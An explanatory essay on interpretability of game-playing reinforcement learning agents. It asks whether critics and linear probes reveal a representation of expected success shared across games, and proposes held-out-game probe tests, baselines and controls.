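# Do game-playing agents represent expected success in one shared format across games?

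## What are actors, critics and torsos in a game-playing agent?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. Video games suit it well because they provide images as input, a small set of actions and a score that can serve as reward. Many game-playing agents have an actor, also called the policy, which chooses the actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Anyone with access to the network can read the critic's estimate as a measure of expected success. It is much harder to tell whether an agent that plays many different games represents expected success internally in one shared format or in a separate format for each game.

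### Reward, return and value

At each step of a game, the agent receives an observation (usually the picture on the screen), picks an action and gets a reward, a single number that is very often zero. The state is the full situation of the game at that moment, including anything off screen. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), a book-length overview of the field, distinguishes observations from states but, like much of the literature, treats them as the same when the observation reveals the state.

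The reward at a single step is a poor guide to action, since a well-timed jump over a pit usually earns nothing by itself. Agents therefore learn from the return, the discounted sum of the rewards that follow a given moment:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ (gamma) is the discount, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The value of a state is the return an agent can expect from it if it keeps following its current policy.

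Suppose an agent is three steps from a coin, the only reward is 1 for collecting it, and the discount is 0.9. If the agent is certain to get there, the state one step from the coin has value 1, the state two steps away has value 0.9, and the state three steps away has value 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Murphy works through a similar small chain in which every estimate starts at zero and the updates spread backwards from the reward. The first successful run sets the estimate for the final move to 1, the second sets the estimate for the move before it to 0.9, and the third sets the estimate for the move before that to 0.81.

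If the same agent fell into a pit half the time on its way to the coin, the value three steps from the coin would drop to about 0.4, even though the screen would look the same. Value depends on both the state and the policy, so it keeps changing during training as the agent improves.

### One actor-critic update

During training, the critic has to estimate these values. Suppose it estimates 0.5 when the agent is three steps from the coin. The actor picks "run right", the agent reaches the coin, and the actual return from three steps away is 0.81. The advantage is how much better the action turned out than the critic predicted, which here is 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31.

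The critic then moves its estimate part of the way towards the return. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new estimate is 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.31 = 0.531. The actor's weights change in proportion to the advantage of 0.31, making "run right" more probable in that state. If the agent had fallen into the pit, the return would have been 0 and the advantage −0.5, so the critic's estimate would have dropped to 0.45 and "run right" would have become less probable.

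*Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (Hessel, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) gives the general rule. The actor's weights move along (G − v(s)) ∇log π(a|s). Here v(s) is the critic's estimate, π(a|s) is the probability that the actor gives to action a in state s, and ∇log π(a|s) is the direction in weight space that raises this probability. The critic's weights move to reduce the squared error (G − v(s))².

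*Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes the critic's estimate as a moving bar that an action must clear before the update reinforces it. Without the bar, any action followed by positive reward becomes more likely, including bad ones. If one option gives a reward of 1 and another gives 0.8, an agent that happens to try the second becomes more inclined to repeat it. Subtracting the estimate leaves the average update unchanged but alters each single update, and the agent learns from single updates. For simple one-step games with fixed rewards and one best option, Liu and colleagues prove that the agent ends at the best option with or without the subtraction. With it, every sample eventually moves the actor in the right direction, whereas without it, updates in the wrong direction never stop if some inferior option gives a positive reward.

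In practice, agents usually learn before the game ends. They combine the real reward from a few steps with the critic's estimate of the remaining return, which is called bootstrapping. If the agent has taken one step towards the coin without reward, and the critic's estimate for the next state is 0.7, the estimated return is 0 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The critic's errors therefore enter its own training targets, which is one reason to be careful about what we conclude from an agent having a critic. Most of the Procgen agents discussed below learn with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a version of this update that limits how much the policy can change in one round.

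### One torso or two

A neural network computes these outputs from the screen. Its torso is the stack of layers that turns an observation into features, which are a list of numbers. A head is a final layer that computes one output from those features. The policy head gives a probability for each action, and the value head gives a single number. In the agent that Hessel and colleagues trained, both heads are linear, so the value head multiplies each feature by a weight, then sums the products and a constant.

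The actor and critic are commonly arranged in one of two ways. They can be two heads on a shared torso, which Murphy calls a common layout, or each can have its own torso, which makes the agent decoupled.

*Phasic Policy Gradient* (Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues, 2020) describes the trade-off between a shared torso and separate networks. With a shared torso, features learned for predicting reward can also help choose actions, and vice versa. But the two objectives can interfere, the designer must decide how much weight each gets, and both must learn from the same data for about the same number of passes. Separate networks avoid the interference but need roughly twice as many parameters. The paper's compromise is to train separate networks but periodically train the actor's torso to predict value as well, through an extra value head used only for that purpose. This method needed less experience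 than PPO to learn nearly every Procgen game. A single-network version did almost as well when it blocked the critic's training signal from reaching the shared layers most of the time. The two-network version deliberately puts value information in both the actor and the critic, which matters when a researcher later finds it in the actor.

A second argument for separate torsos is that the actor and critic need different information. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an imaginary assembly line on which an agent inspects parts and accepts or rejects them. The ideal actor's torso only needs to distinguish parts to accept from parts to reject. The critic's torso also needs to represent how many parts are still to come, because the return depends on that number. Garcin and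 colleagues conclude that one torso will generally not be the best for both.

There is some evidence that the conflict does harm. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) argues that accurate value prediction pushes a shared torso towards incidental details of the training levels, which then mislead the actor on other levels. In its experiment, PPO agents trained on 200 to 10,000 levels of a game tended to score better on new levels when their critics had larger errors. But the number of training levels also varied, so the correlation alone cannot establish the cause. *Reinforcement learning to choose optimizers* (2026) uses separate networks based on the same argument.

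In either layout, an ordinary actor-critic agent needs its critic only during training. Hessel and colleagues note that values are "not needed for action selection" once training is over, and Liu and colleagues discard the critic when they deploy the actor. One could therefore delete the value head after training without changing how the agent plays, or the critic's whole torso if the agent is decoupled. With a shared torso, the features that the value head read remain, and the policy head can still use them. Other kinds of agent use value estimates during play: Q-learning agents have no separate actor and pick the action with the highest estimated value, and some agents, such as MuZero, use value estimates to guide a search ahead.

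### What a linear probe shows

A linear probe tests whether some quantity is present in those features. The researcher freezes the trained network, runs it through many moments of play, and records the features at each moment along with the quantity, such as the return that followed. The researcher then fits a small linear model to predict the quantity from the features, and tests it on moments left out of the fitting. A linear value head makes the same kind of prediction, but it learns along with the agent and shapes the torso, while the probe is fitted afterwards and leaves the network unchanged.

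Success on the left-out moments shows that the features contain information about the quantity in a form that a weighted sum can extract. The reader is kept this simple because a powerful model might compute the answer itself. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, makes the underlying point that an algorithm using linear value estimates cannot recover something the features do not represent. Failure is less informative, because the information may be there in a form that no weighted sum can extract.

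Probes for value work in some systems unrelated to video games. In *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026), a lightweight probe on a language model's internal states predicts the model's expected reward on a given prompt well enough to replace a separate critic during training.

Even when a probe succeeds, the agent may not use the information that the probe reads. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) fits linear probes to the hidden states of language-model agents to read off which action has the higher value. In one of its tasks, the agent moves around a partly known map, and the probe predicts a value for each of the four possible moves. The agents' choices did not reliably follow the probes' ordering of the actions. A probe may also read a feature that only correlates with expected success. In the coin example, a feature that tracks distance to the coin would let a probe predict return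 very well, but a pit can lower expected success without changing that distance.

### Atari and Procgen

Most of the evidence comes from two collections of games. The older one is the Arcade Learning Environment (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012), which is built on an emulator of the Atari 2600 console. The agent sees the screen, 160 by 210 pixels, and has 18 joystick actions. The reward is usually the change in the game's score, so its size varies widely between games. One learning method averaged 16 points in Boxing and 6,459 in H.E.R.O. Bellemare and colleagues tuned their methods on five games and evaluated them on fifty others, but the agent learned each of the fifty from scratch, so the evaluation tested the learning method rather than transfer between games.

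Most later Atari researchers trained a separate agent for each game. Hessel and colleagues instead trained a single network on 57 Atari games at once, and it reached a median score of 110% of a human player's.

The second collection is Procgen. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) designed it to test whether agents generalise, and describe it in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. All 16 games give the agent a 64 by 64 colour image and the same 15 actions. A program generates a practically endless supply of levels for each game, where a level is one instance of the game, such as a particular map. In CoinRun, the player starts at the far left and must reach a coin at the far right, past saws, enemies and chasms. The best possible score is 10 and the usual discount is 0.999, so a state from which the agent is certain to reach the coin in a hundred steps is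 worth about 9.06. With the discount of 0.9 from the coin example, the same state would be worth about 0.0003. At 0.999, value in CoinRun is close to ten times the probability of reaching the coin, which is about as near to "expected success" as a critic's output gets.

In the standard experiment, an agent trains on a limited set of levels and is tested on the full range. Cobbe and colleagues recommend training on 500 levels at the hard setting and 200 at the easy one, and *Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes training on the first 200 levels as common practice. Agents overfit badly to small sets, and in some games they needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores.

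All of this happens within one game at a time, which is easy to miss because the papers use the terms "multiple environments" and "generalisation". When Liu and colleagues study one actor across many Procgen environments, those environments are 200 levels of a single game. The researchers repeat the experiment with a new agent for each of the 16 games.

Even so, learning value across levels causes problems. Liu and colleagues describe an easy level and a hard level that share one state. The right and wrong actions yield 1 and 0.9 in the easy level, and 0.2 and 0 in the hard one. A critic that doesn't distinguish the levels settles near the average, 0.6. The wrong action in the easy level then looks 0.3 better than expected, and the right action in the hard level looks 0.4 worse. Giving the critic a separate value head for each training level raised the combined score on 600 unseen levels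 per game by 40.8%. In a separate test with a simulated walking robot, a completely separate value network for each terrain learned much more slowly than separate heads on a shared torso, so shared features helped even where the values differed.

A minority of studies train one agent on several Procgen games. *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Modulating Masks* (2022), for example, uses a sequence of six games, each with its own reward scale. Success with a probe on new levels of CoinRun does not show whether the same probe would work in a maze or a space battle.

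### Why the format matters

Suppose an agent plays fifty games, and one signal among its features rises whenever play is going well, whether the game involves a coin, a maze or a spaceship. That signal would be a candidate for a general goal, a single quantity the agent might pursue in every game, perhaps including new ones. To count as a goal, it would also have to influence the actor, and a critic that is not used after training cannot provide that influence during play. If the agent instead represents success with unrelated patterns in different games, it looks more like a collection of game-specific skills in one network, and there would be little reason to expect it to pursue anything in particular in an unfamiliar game.

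## What does having a critic guarantee about expected success?

A critic guarantees that anyone with access to the network can read the agent's estimate of future reward in one place. The estimate may still be wrong, may be missing from the rest of the network, and may take a different form in each game.

### The estimate is readable by construction

The value head in the Atari agent that Hessel and colleagues trained is the weighted sum described earlier:

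v(s) = w · f(s) + b

where f(s) stands for the torso's features, w for the weights and b for the constant. The agent then rescales the result by two numbers per game, which leaves it linear. A linear probe has exactly the same form. One linear probe on these features therefore always reproduces the critic's estimate perfectly, namely the probe that copies the value head's weights.

Suppose a researcher trains a probe on these features to predict the critic's output, and the probe explains 99% of the variance. The researcher has recovered w, the value head's weights, which could have been read directly from the network. The same would happen with an agent that plays badly, or even with an untrained network, because the value head is a linear function of its input whatever that input contains.

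This guarantee covers only the critic's estimate. A probe can also be trained to predict the return that actually followed each moment of play, and the architecture doesn't ensure that such a probe will succeed. In papers, "value probe" may refer to either kind, so it is worth checking which.

The guarantee also covers only the features that the value head reads directly. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied an actor-critic agent that plays a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. The agent has a layer of 256 units between its recurrent layers and its two heads. Linear probes on the recurrent layers, before this extra layer, explained between 97.7% and 99.7% of the variance in the critic's output. The architecture did not force this result, so we can learn something about the agent from it, although the researchers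 suspect a mundane explanation, discussed below.

### The estimate can be inaccurate

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, compared critics' estimates with the returns agents obtained. On a simulated walking robot, the critics fitted their training targets well, even on held-out data, but their estimates were off from the true value by about 50%. Because of bootstrapping, the targets include the critic's own earlier estimates, so a critic can match its targets closely while both are wrong.

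These inaccurate critics were still very useful for training, as agents trained without any baseline earned almost ten times less reward. Good play is therefore weak evidence that the critic is accurate. Marchesini and Amato (2023), in *Improving Deep Policy Gradients with Value Function Search*, also describe value networks that get stuck and struggle to fit the actual return. They searched among slightly altered copies of the value network for a better fit, and the resulting agents learned faster and scored higher.

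A critic can also be wrong because it cannot distinguish two situations, as with the easy and hard levels that share a state. Liu and colleagues also measured this in an agent that balances a pole on a cart, using two versions of the task, one with five times the gravity of the other. The critic's estimate for the starting position settled between the values for the two versions, so it was wrong for both. Adding one learned constant per version recovered only part of the lost performance, which suggests that the size of the error varied from state to state.

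Training only corrects the estimate in states that the agent visits, but the formula above gives a number for any image, including one from a game the agent has never played. If the agent has a separate value head for each game, a new game has no head, and someone would have to decide which of the existing heads to use.

### The rest of the network may look different

In a decoupled agent, the value head takes its input from the critic's torso, so having a critic guarantees a readable value estimate there but not in the actor's torso. Experiments are needed to determine whether the actor's torso holds any value information. Even when the actor and critic share a torso, being able to read the estimate from its features does not mean that those features mainly represent value.

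Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026), in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, trained two agents to find the goal in a labyrinth modelled on one that neuroscientists use with mice. One agent learned with DQN, a form of Q-learning, and the other with PPO, using a shared torso for its actor and critic. The networks had the same architecture except for their output heads. They then measured how similar each network's features were for every pair of locations in the maze.

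The DQN agent had similar features for locations in equivalent positions in the maze's structure, which in this maze also have the same value. The PPO agent had similar features for locations that share a best action, and only 5% of those pairs are also structurally equivalent. The PPO critic's estimates were less faithful than the DQN agent's, and the researchers infer that the actor's training signal dominated the torso it shares with the critic. They found the same qualitative pattern in a pole-balancing task and in the Atari game Pong.

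The PPO agent still had a value head, so its value estimate could be read from the torso's last features as a weighted sum. That sum needs only one direction among hundreds, and the others can represent unrelated things.

Two games can also use different directions for value. Suppose a torso has just two features and each game has its own value head. The head for a maze reads only the first feature, and the head for a space battle reads only the second. Both critics could be perfect, and each estimate would be readable by construction, but the maze head applied to the space battle would return a number unrelated to how the battle is going. If the designers instead give the agent a single value head for all its games, one set of weights reads the critic's estimate in every game. This is also a result of the design, and it leaves open whether the layers before the head represent value in the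 same way across games.

### Value is different from the probability of success

Even a perfectly accurate value estimate is not a probability of success, because discounting makes it depend on both how likely the reward is and how far away it is. With a discount of 0.99, a certain reward of 1 that is 100 steps away has a value of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, the same as a 37% chance of getting that reward immediately.

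Value also depends on how often a game gives rewards, because it adds them up. For example, two agents might never fail, but one plays a game that gives a reward of 1 every 10 steps and the other plays a game that gives the same reward every 100 steps. If play continues indefinitely and the discount is 0.99, the value just after a reward is about 9.5 in the first game and about 0.58 in the second. A value of 2 would be a bad sign in the first game, even though it is higher than any value possible in the second.

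Reward clipping also changes what a critic's output means. Designers of Atari agents often clip every reward to the range from −1 to 1 so that games with large scores do not dominate training. Gains of 10 and 1,000 points then both count as 1. If one route through a game leads to a single gain of 1,000 and another leads to three quick gains of 10, the first adds far more to the score, but a critic trained on clipped rewards should rate the second almost three times as high. Hessel and colleagues point out that if no reward is negative, an agent with clipped rewards learns to maximise how often it scores, regardless of how many points it gains. A probe trained on such an agent can at best recover the expected frequency of scoring, which in some games is a poor guide to whether the agent is winning.

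Finally, value depends on the current policy, so it can change greatly during training. In Hessel and colleagues' agent, the running average of returns in Crazy Climber and Q*bert moved across several orders of magnitude. Researchers who probe an agent for value should therefore label the data with returns from that same agent at the same point in training.

Value is close to success probability in the narrow case where the only reward comes at the end and the discount is near 1. CoinRun with its usual discount roughly fits this case, but most Atari games don't.

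### Probes as a cheap test of features

Researchers first used reward probes in Atari to find out which features are good to learn from. *Light-weight probing of unsupervised representations for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2022) compares ways of pretraining a torso on recorded play without using the game's rewards. The direct approach is to train an agent on top of each torso, but this takes 8 to 12 hours per run and the results vary a lot between runs. The paper proposes freezing the torso and fitting two linear probes, which takes about ten minutes per run. One probe predicts whether a reward occurs in the current state, and the other predicts which action an expert would take.

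In tests on nine Atari games, the reward probe's ranking of pretraining methods agreed closely with their ranking by final game scores after full training. The action probe's ranking agreed less closely, with rank correlations of 0.57 or 0.39 depending on how the scores were averaged.

Zhang and colleagues describe predicting the current reward as similar to predicting value with a very small discount factor, and so as a lower bound on how well the features can encode value. We think this is reasonable as a loose description but not as a strict bound. A feature that activates when a shot hits its target predicts the current reward perfectly but carries no information about rewards over the next fifty steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, most of the value usually comes from later steps.

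Later work used the same method with different targets. *On the Importance of Feature Decorrelation for Unsupervised Representation Learning* (2023) reused the reward and action probes on Atari, and each probe took under five minutes to fit. *Sliding Puzzles Gym* (2024) applied linear probes to the torsos of trained agents, including PPO agents, that solve sliding-tile puzzles from images. The probes predicted the arrangement of the tiles, and agents with more accurate probes tended to need less experience to learn.

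These studies used probes to rank torsos. Taufeeque and colleagues instead used one to look for an agent's own value estimate. In *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, where a probe replaces the critic during training, the linear probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.834 with the target, and none of the seven small neural networks tried in its place had a higher one. At least in that setting, keeping the probe linear did little harm to its predictions.

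### Which baselines make a probe informative?

A high probe score means little until we know how well a probe could score if the agent had learned nothing about expected success. Four comparisons seem especially important for games.

Zhang and colleagues warn that rewarded and unrewarded states may look so different that even a randomly initialised network separates them. Fitting the same probe to an untrained copy of the agent tests this directly. *Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes* (2022) reports such a test for a probe that predicts a maze's layout from an agent model's memory. A constant guess was 80.8% accurate, and the probe on an untrained model did only marginally better, so the higher scores on trained models reflected something learned in training.

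A stricter comparison uses a network that has had every kind of training except the one in question. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) fitted probes that monitor whether a robot is making progress on its task. The probes worked better on a model trained to produce robot actions than on the image-and-text model it was built from. The researchers hypothesize that learning to predict actions gave the model features that better detect when it is starting to fail, but they did not test this separately.

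If a linear probe can predict the return from the screen alone, the agent's features may not have added anything. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) compares probes on the raw input with probes on the internal state of a Sokoban agent, whose input was a grid of symbols instead of an image. The probes predicted, for each square, the direction in which the agent would later step onto it or push a box off it. Those on the internal state did far better. Letting the probes see neighbouring squares helped the raw-input probes a lot and the others very little, which suggests that the agent had already gathered the relevant information at each square.

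In Taufeeque and colleagues' version of Sokoban, the agent loses 0.1 for every step, gains 1 for each box it places, and gains 10 for finishing. If all four boxes remain and the agent will finish in n steps, the return without discounting is 14 − 0.1n. The number of steps left therefore nearly determines the value, and the researchers think their very accurate probe was probably counting, indirectly, the squares the agent would step on. They also looked for signs that the network stored separate values for alternative plans and found none.

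Counting the steps left is a good way to estimate value in Sokoban, where more steps left means a lower value, but it would not carry over to other games. In a game where the agent scores for as long as it survives, more steps left means a higher value.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for a similar problem in language models. Its probes predict which of a model's internal states, taken from different points in a chain of reasoning, will lead to a correct answer when transplanted. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. The researchers therefore shuffled the success labels among states at the same position and refitted the probes. All 50 probes trained on the real labels beat their shuffled counterparts. For a game-playing agent, the equivalent would be to shuffle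 the returns among moments with the same number of steps left. If a value probe does no better than its shuffled version, it is probably only tracking the time left.

Shuffled labels also test the probe itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), which studied language models, introduced tasks with random labels that a probe can solve only by memorising them. It recommends judging a probe by how much better it does on the real task than on the random one. Linear probes often scored higher than more powerful ones on this measure.

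Many Atari games display the running score, and Zhang and colleagues note that earlier researchers had already used probes to recover it from features. A high score may predict a high return because the agent is having a good run, or a low return because the game is nearly over and there is little left to win. To check whether a probe relies on the score, one can fit a small model given only the score and the number of lives left, or cover the score and see whether the probe still works.

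These comparisons matter more when a probe has to work across games, because many Atari games display clocks, life counters and scores. A probe could pass a held-out-game test by reading one of these, even if the agent had no shared representation of expected success.

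## What would a shared value format across games be, and how could one test for it?

An agent that plays many games could represent expected success "in one format" in three senses, and evidence for one may be only weak evidence for the others.

The weakest form of shared value format is a shared output scale. The critic's estimates for different games use the same units, so an estimate of 0.5 means the same expected success in a maze as in a space battle. Designers usually create this shared scale by normalising rewards or returns, and it concerns only the network's outputs.

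A shared value format concerns the features inside the network. For a state s, write the features as

f(s) = c + a · v(s) · d + everything else

where v(s) is the value of the state, d is a direction among the features, c is a shift, a is a positive stretch, and "everything else" is variation unrelated to value. The agent has a shared value format if d is the same in every game. The shift and the stretch may differ from game to game.

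The boldest claim is shared use: in every game, the actor's choices depend on where the features lie along d.

An agent can have a shared value format without a shared output scale, because the stretch can vary between games. The reverse is also possible, as a small example shows.

### A two-feature example

Suppose again that the torso has two features and each game has its own value head. In game A, a state of value v produces the features (v, 0), and the head has weights (1, 0). In game B, the same value produces (0, v), and the head has weights (0, 1). Both heads return v in the same units, so the agent has a shared output scale. It has no shared value format, because the torso represents v with a different feature in each game.

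A single probe fit to moments from both games can use the weights (1, 1), which give v + 0 = v in game A and 0 + v = v in game B. This pooled probe is perfect, even on new episodes, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that the agent uses a common code for value.

A probe fitted only to game A gets the weights (1, 0). The second feature is 0 throughout game A, so the data do not determine its weight, and the usual penalty on large weights sets that weight to 0. In game B, this probe outputs 0 at every moment, whether the agent is about to win or lose.

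The same probe would do much better in a game C that stores value as (2v + 3, 0). States worth 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 would get readings of 3.2, 4.0 and 4.8. These readings are too high but rank the states correctly, as expected from a shared value format with a game-specific shift and stretch.

A pooled probe can also succeed in a larger agent that has no shared value format. Suppose an agent has 512 features and stores value along a different direction in each of 50 games. The probe needs weights whose dot product with each game's direction is 1. That gives 50 equations in 512 unknowns, which have a solution whenever the 50 directions are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. A real probe must also ignore whatever else the features vary with, so the fit is harder than this count suggests, but a good pooled score still can't show a shared value format. A single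 value head that serves all the games can't show one either, since training can find the weights (1, 1) in the small example just as a probe can.

Some multi-game agents are built in a way that allows a different format for each game. In *Policy Distillation* (2015), Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues trained one network to play ten Atari games by copying ten single-game agents, and gave it a separate output layer for each game. The network reached 89.3% of its teachers' scores on average. Its output layers produced action preferences instead of values, but separate value heads would also allow separate formats.

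Neuroscientists face the same problem when they ask whether a brain area represents something abstractly. They measure cross-condition generalisation performance by fitting a decoder without any trials from one condition, then testing it on those trials (*Cognitive maps and schizophrenia*, 2024). *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization* (2026) applies this measure to people playing a game with prey on a screen. A classifier learns to tell from brain activity whether the player's own position is on the left or right, and is then tested on the prey's position. The paper warns that a decoder may fail to generalise even when one code is a linear transformation of the other. In the two-feature example, swapping the features turns game A's code exactly into game B's, but the probe from game A still fails.

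How much we can conclude from a decoder depends on how far from its training data it still works. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) illustrates this with pictures of cats and dogs. A linear decoder fitted to particular pictures should work on new recordings of the same pictures, even if the recordings come from the retina. Showing that a brain area separates cats from dogs requires testing the decoder on different cats and dogs. For a value probe, testing on new episodes of the same games is like testing on new recordings of the same pictures, and testing on new games is like testing on different animals.

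### The held-out-game test step by step

The test needs one agent that plays all the games reasonably well. The researcher trains the probe on some of the games and tests it on the rest. If the agent had never played the held-out games, the probe might fail only because the torso had not learned to extract the relevant features.

The probe's labels should be the returns that actually followed each moment, because a probe trained on the critic's own estimates may only recover the value head. These returns should use the same discount, reward processing and definition of an episode's end as the agent's training. For example, the agents in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (2019) treat the loss of a life as the end of an episode, so the return at any moment excludes rewards earned after the next lost life.

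A single return is also a noisy measure of value. Emulators can restore a saved state, so researchers can let the agent play on from the same moment many times and average the returns. For its shopping task, *Represented but Not Used* estimates the value of each option from 40 sampled continuations.

Rusu and colleagues note that returns are very similar across many states when the agent acts many times a second or rewards are rare, so a probe tested on neighbouring frames would mostly be ranking noise. Sampling moments far apart helps, and so does starting episodes from varied positions. Rusu and colleagues started their evaluation games from positions that human experts had reached, and a probing study could do the same to collect both promising and hopeless situations under the same policy.

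The researcher first fits a separate probe to each game and tests it on other episodes of that game. These within-game scores set a ceiling for the transfer scores. The researcher then trains one probe on, say, 40 of 57 Atari games, weighting each game equally, and tests it on the other 17. To choose the layer and regularization strength, the researcher should hold out some of the 40 training games in turn, so that the 17 test games don't influence those choices.

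Three scores answer different questions:

- The raw R² compares the probe's numbers with the returns. It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the game's average, and negative for anything worse than that guess.
- The rank correlation within each game measures only whether better moments get higher readings.
- The rescaled R² allows the probe one shift and one stretch per game, which the researcher fits on a few separate episodes.

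In game C, the three readings above have a raw R² of about −115, a rank correlation of 1 and a rescaled R² of 1, so reporting only the raw R² would hide a perfectly shared format. Within one game, shifting the readings or stretching them by a positive factor doesn't change the rank correlation. Rescaling therefore affects it only when the researcher ranks moments from several games together. Without rescaling, every moment in game C would rank above every moment in game A. *Understanding the computation of time using neural network models* (2019) similarly compares a decoder applied unchanged to a new condition with one that first shifts the new data so that its centre matches that of the training data.

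The researcher also needs a chance baseline for the transfer score. One option is to apply a different random rotation to each game's features, around that game's average. This keeps the information within each game but destroys any direction the games share, so any transfer score that remains comes from the procedure and not from the agent. The uncertainty should reflect the number of games, not frames, since a million frames from 17 test games give a sample size of only 17.

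### Comparing the directions themselves

A second check is to measure the angle between the weights of the within-game probes. Two random directions among 512 features have a cosine of roughly 0.04 in magnitude, so even a cosine of 0.3 would be far above chance. But noise keeps the cosine below 1 even when the true directions are identical. The researcher can estimate this noise ceiling by fitting two probes to separate halves of the same game's data and measuring the cosine between them.

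Johnston, Fine and colleagues (2023) made this comparison in six macaques in *Semi-orthogonal subspaces for value mediate a tradeoff between binding and generalization*. The monkeys chose between two gambles for juice, one on the left of a screen and one on the right, while the researchers recorded 929 neurons in five reward-related brain regions. For each neuron, they estimated how strongly its activity changed with the value of a left offer and of a right offer. The two sets of estimates correlated less than the noise ceiling in all five regions, but more than zero in four of them. In those four regions, the value directions for left and right offers were therefore partly aligned.

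Johnston and colleagues argue that this is a useful compromise. Distinct directions help the brain track which value belongs to which offer, and the overlap lets a decoder trained on one side partly work on the other. A game-playing agent rarely has to hold values for two games at once, so this reason for using distinct directions would be weaker across games than across two offers on one screen.

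Probe weights can also differ when the value format is shared. Suppose game D produces the features (v + u, u), where u is a nuisance such as the number of enemies on screen. Value affects only the first feature, as in game A, but the best probe subtracts u, so its weights are (1, −1), 45 degrees from game A's (1, 0). It therefore helps to also estimate the direction by regressing each feature on value, as Johnston and colleagues did with neurons.

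### Confounds and controls

A probe could pass the held-out-game test by detecting something that merely correlates with value in most games. In video games, the most likely confounds are each fairly easy to control for.

| What the probe may read | Why it could pass | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Time left | In mazes and puzzles, fewer steps left means a higher value | Train on games that reward a quick finish and test on games that reward survival |
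| Reward frequency | Returns are higher wherever rewards come often | Compare moments with the same number of rewards in the last 50 steps |
| On-screen score | Many games show similar digits near the edge of the screen | Replace the digits in recorded frames and see whether the reading changes |
| Lives | Extra lives usually mean more rewards to come | Compare only moments with the same number of lives |
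| Recognising the game | Each game has its own average return | Score each game separately, after subtracting its average |

The control for time left is the strongest, because a probe that tracks time left would rank the moments of a survival game backwards.

Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026) used a finer control in *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, which studies models that operate robots from images and instructions. They compared pairs of moments from the same task and time step but with clearly different outcomes. Their probes picked the better moment in 92% of pairs on average, against about 50% when they randomly swapped the labels. For games, matching on steps elapsed is a good start but doesn't fix the number of steps left, so the researcher may need to match on both.

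A test set would also be hard to pass by appearance alone if it included many pairs of frames that look alike but differ in value, or look different but have similar values. Rusu and colleagues show two frames of Pong that differ by a few pixels but have different action values, and two frames of Space Invaders that look very different but have similar values.

Limited evidence suggests that agents do not represent on-screen details, such as scores and lives, very clearly. *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* fits linear probes to the features of PPO agents and finds that the probes recover game-state variables poorly compared with its baselines. The paper describes this result as preliminary, and even a faint trace of the score can help a transfer probe, so the control for scores and lives is still worth running.

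Replacing digits with other plausible digits is better than covering them with a black box, because the agent has never seen a black box there and its features might change for that reason alone.

### Testing whether the policy uses the direction

Passing all these checks would be evidence that the agent has a shared value format, but not that it uses that format across games. To test for use, a researcher can add a multiple of the direction to the agent's features during play and record what the agent does.

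It is not obvious what the agent should do when the edit raises a state's value, because that value is a single number for all actions and gives no reason to prefer left over right. A researcher can make a testable prediction only about behaviour that normally changes with how well the game is going, such as risking a life for bonus points. They could measure how the agent's risk-taking varies with value in ordinary play, then check whether the edit produces the same shift, including in games the probe was not trained on.

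In the map task for language models in *Represented but Not Used*, the probe identified the best move while the agent chose a worse one at 34.2% to 58.3% of decision points, depending on the model. The agent chose the best move when the probe missed it at no more than 1.8% of decision points. Pushing the model's internal states along the probe's direction had limited and inconsistent effects on its choices.

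The researchers got more consistent effects from a direction they learned by comparing nearly identical situations, such as a map with one cell blocked and the same map with that cell free. From these pairs, they learned how the internal states changed as the values of the moves changed, and they then added such changes during play. As controls, they used edits of the same size along the probe's direction, random directions and a shuffled version of the learned direction. Using the probe as a gauge alongside the learned edits raised one model's average reward in a simulated web shop from 0.358 to 0.452. A researcher could create similar pairs in an Atari game by changing the emulator's memory to remove one enemy.

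Probe directions likely steer badly in part because they don't account for the layers that follow. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which studies a robot-control model, compares a probe's own direction with one calculated by carrying the probe's prediction back through the model's action layers. The second direction does steer the model. So if an edit along a probe's weights has no effect, we can't yet conclude that the policy ignores value.

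### What each result would mean

A transfer test at a layer where the within-game probes fail would be uninformative, because there is no reading to carry over.

If the within-game probes work but the transfer probe does no better than on rotated features, the agent probably uses separate formats, though two other explanations need to be ruled out. There may be too few training games to determine the weights, just as game A alone did not determine the second weight. Or the new game may vary features that stayed constant in the training games, so that irrelevant changes overwhelm the value signal in the probe's output. Repeating the test with 5, 10, 20 and 40 training games helps. If the transfer score keeps rising, there may be a common direction that the smaller samples failed to isolate.

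High rank correlations with a low raw R² would point to a shared value format with a separate scale for each game. If the raw R² is also high, the features share a scale. Consistently negative rank correlations would suggest that the probe found a quantity such as time left, whose relation to value reverses between games.

The most likely outcome may be mixed, where a probe trained on shooting games works in other shooting games but not in mazes. An average over all games would hide this, so the score for each game matters more.

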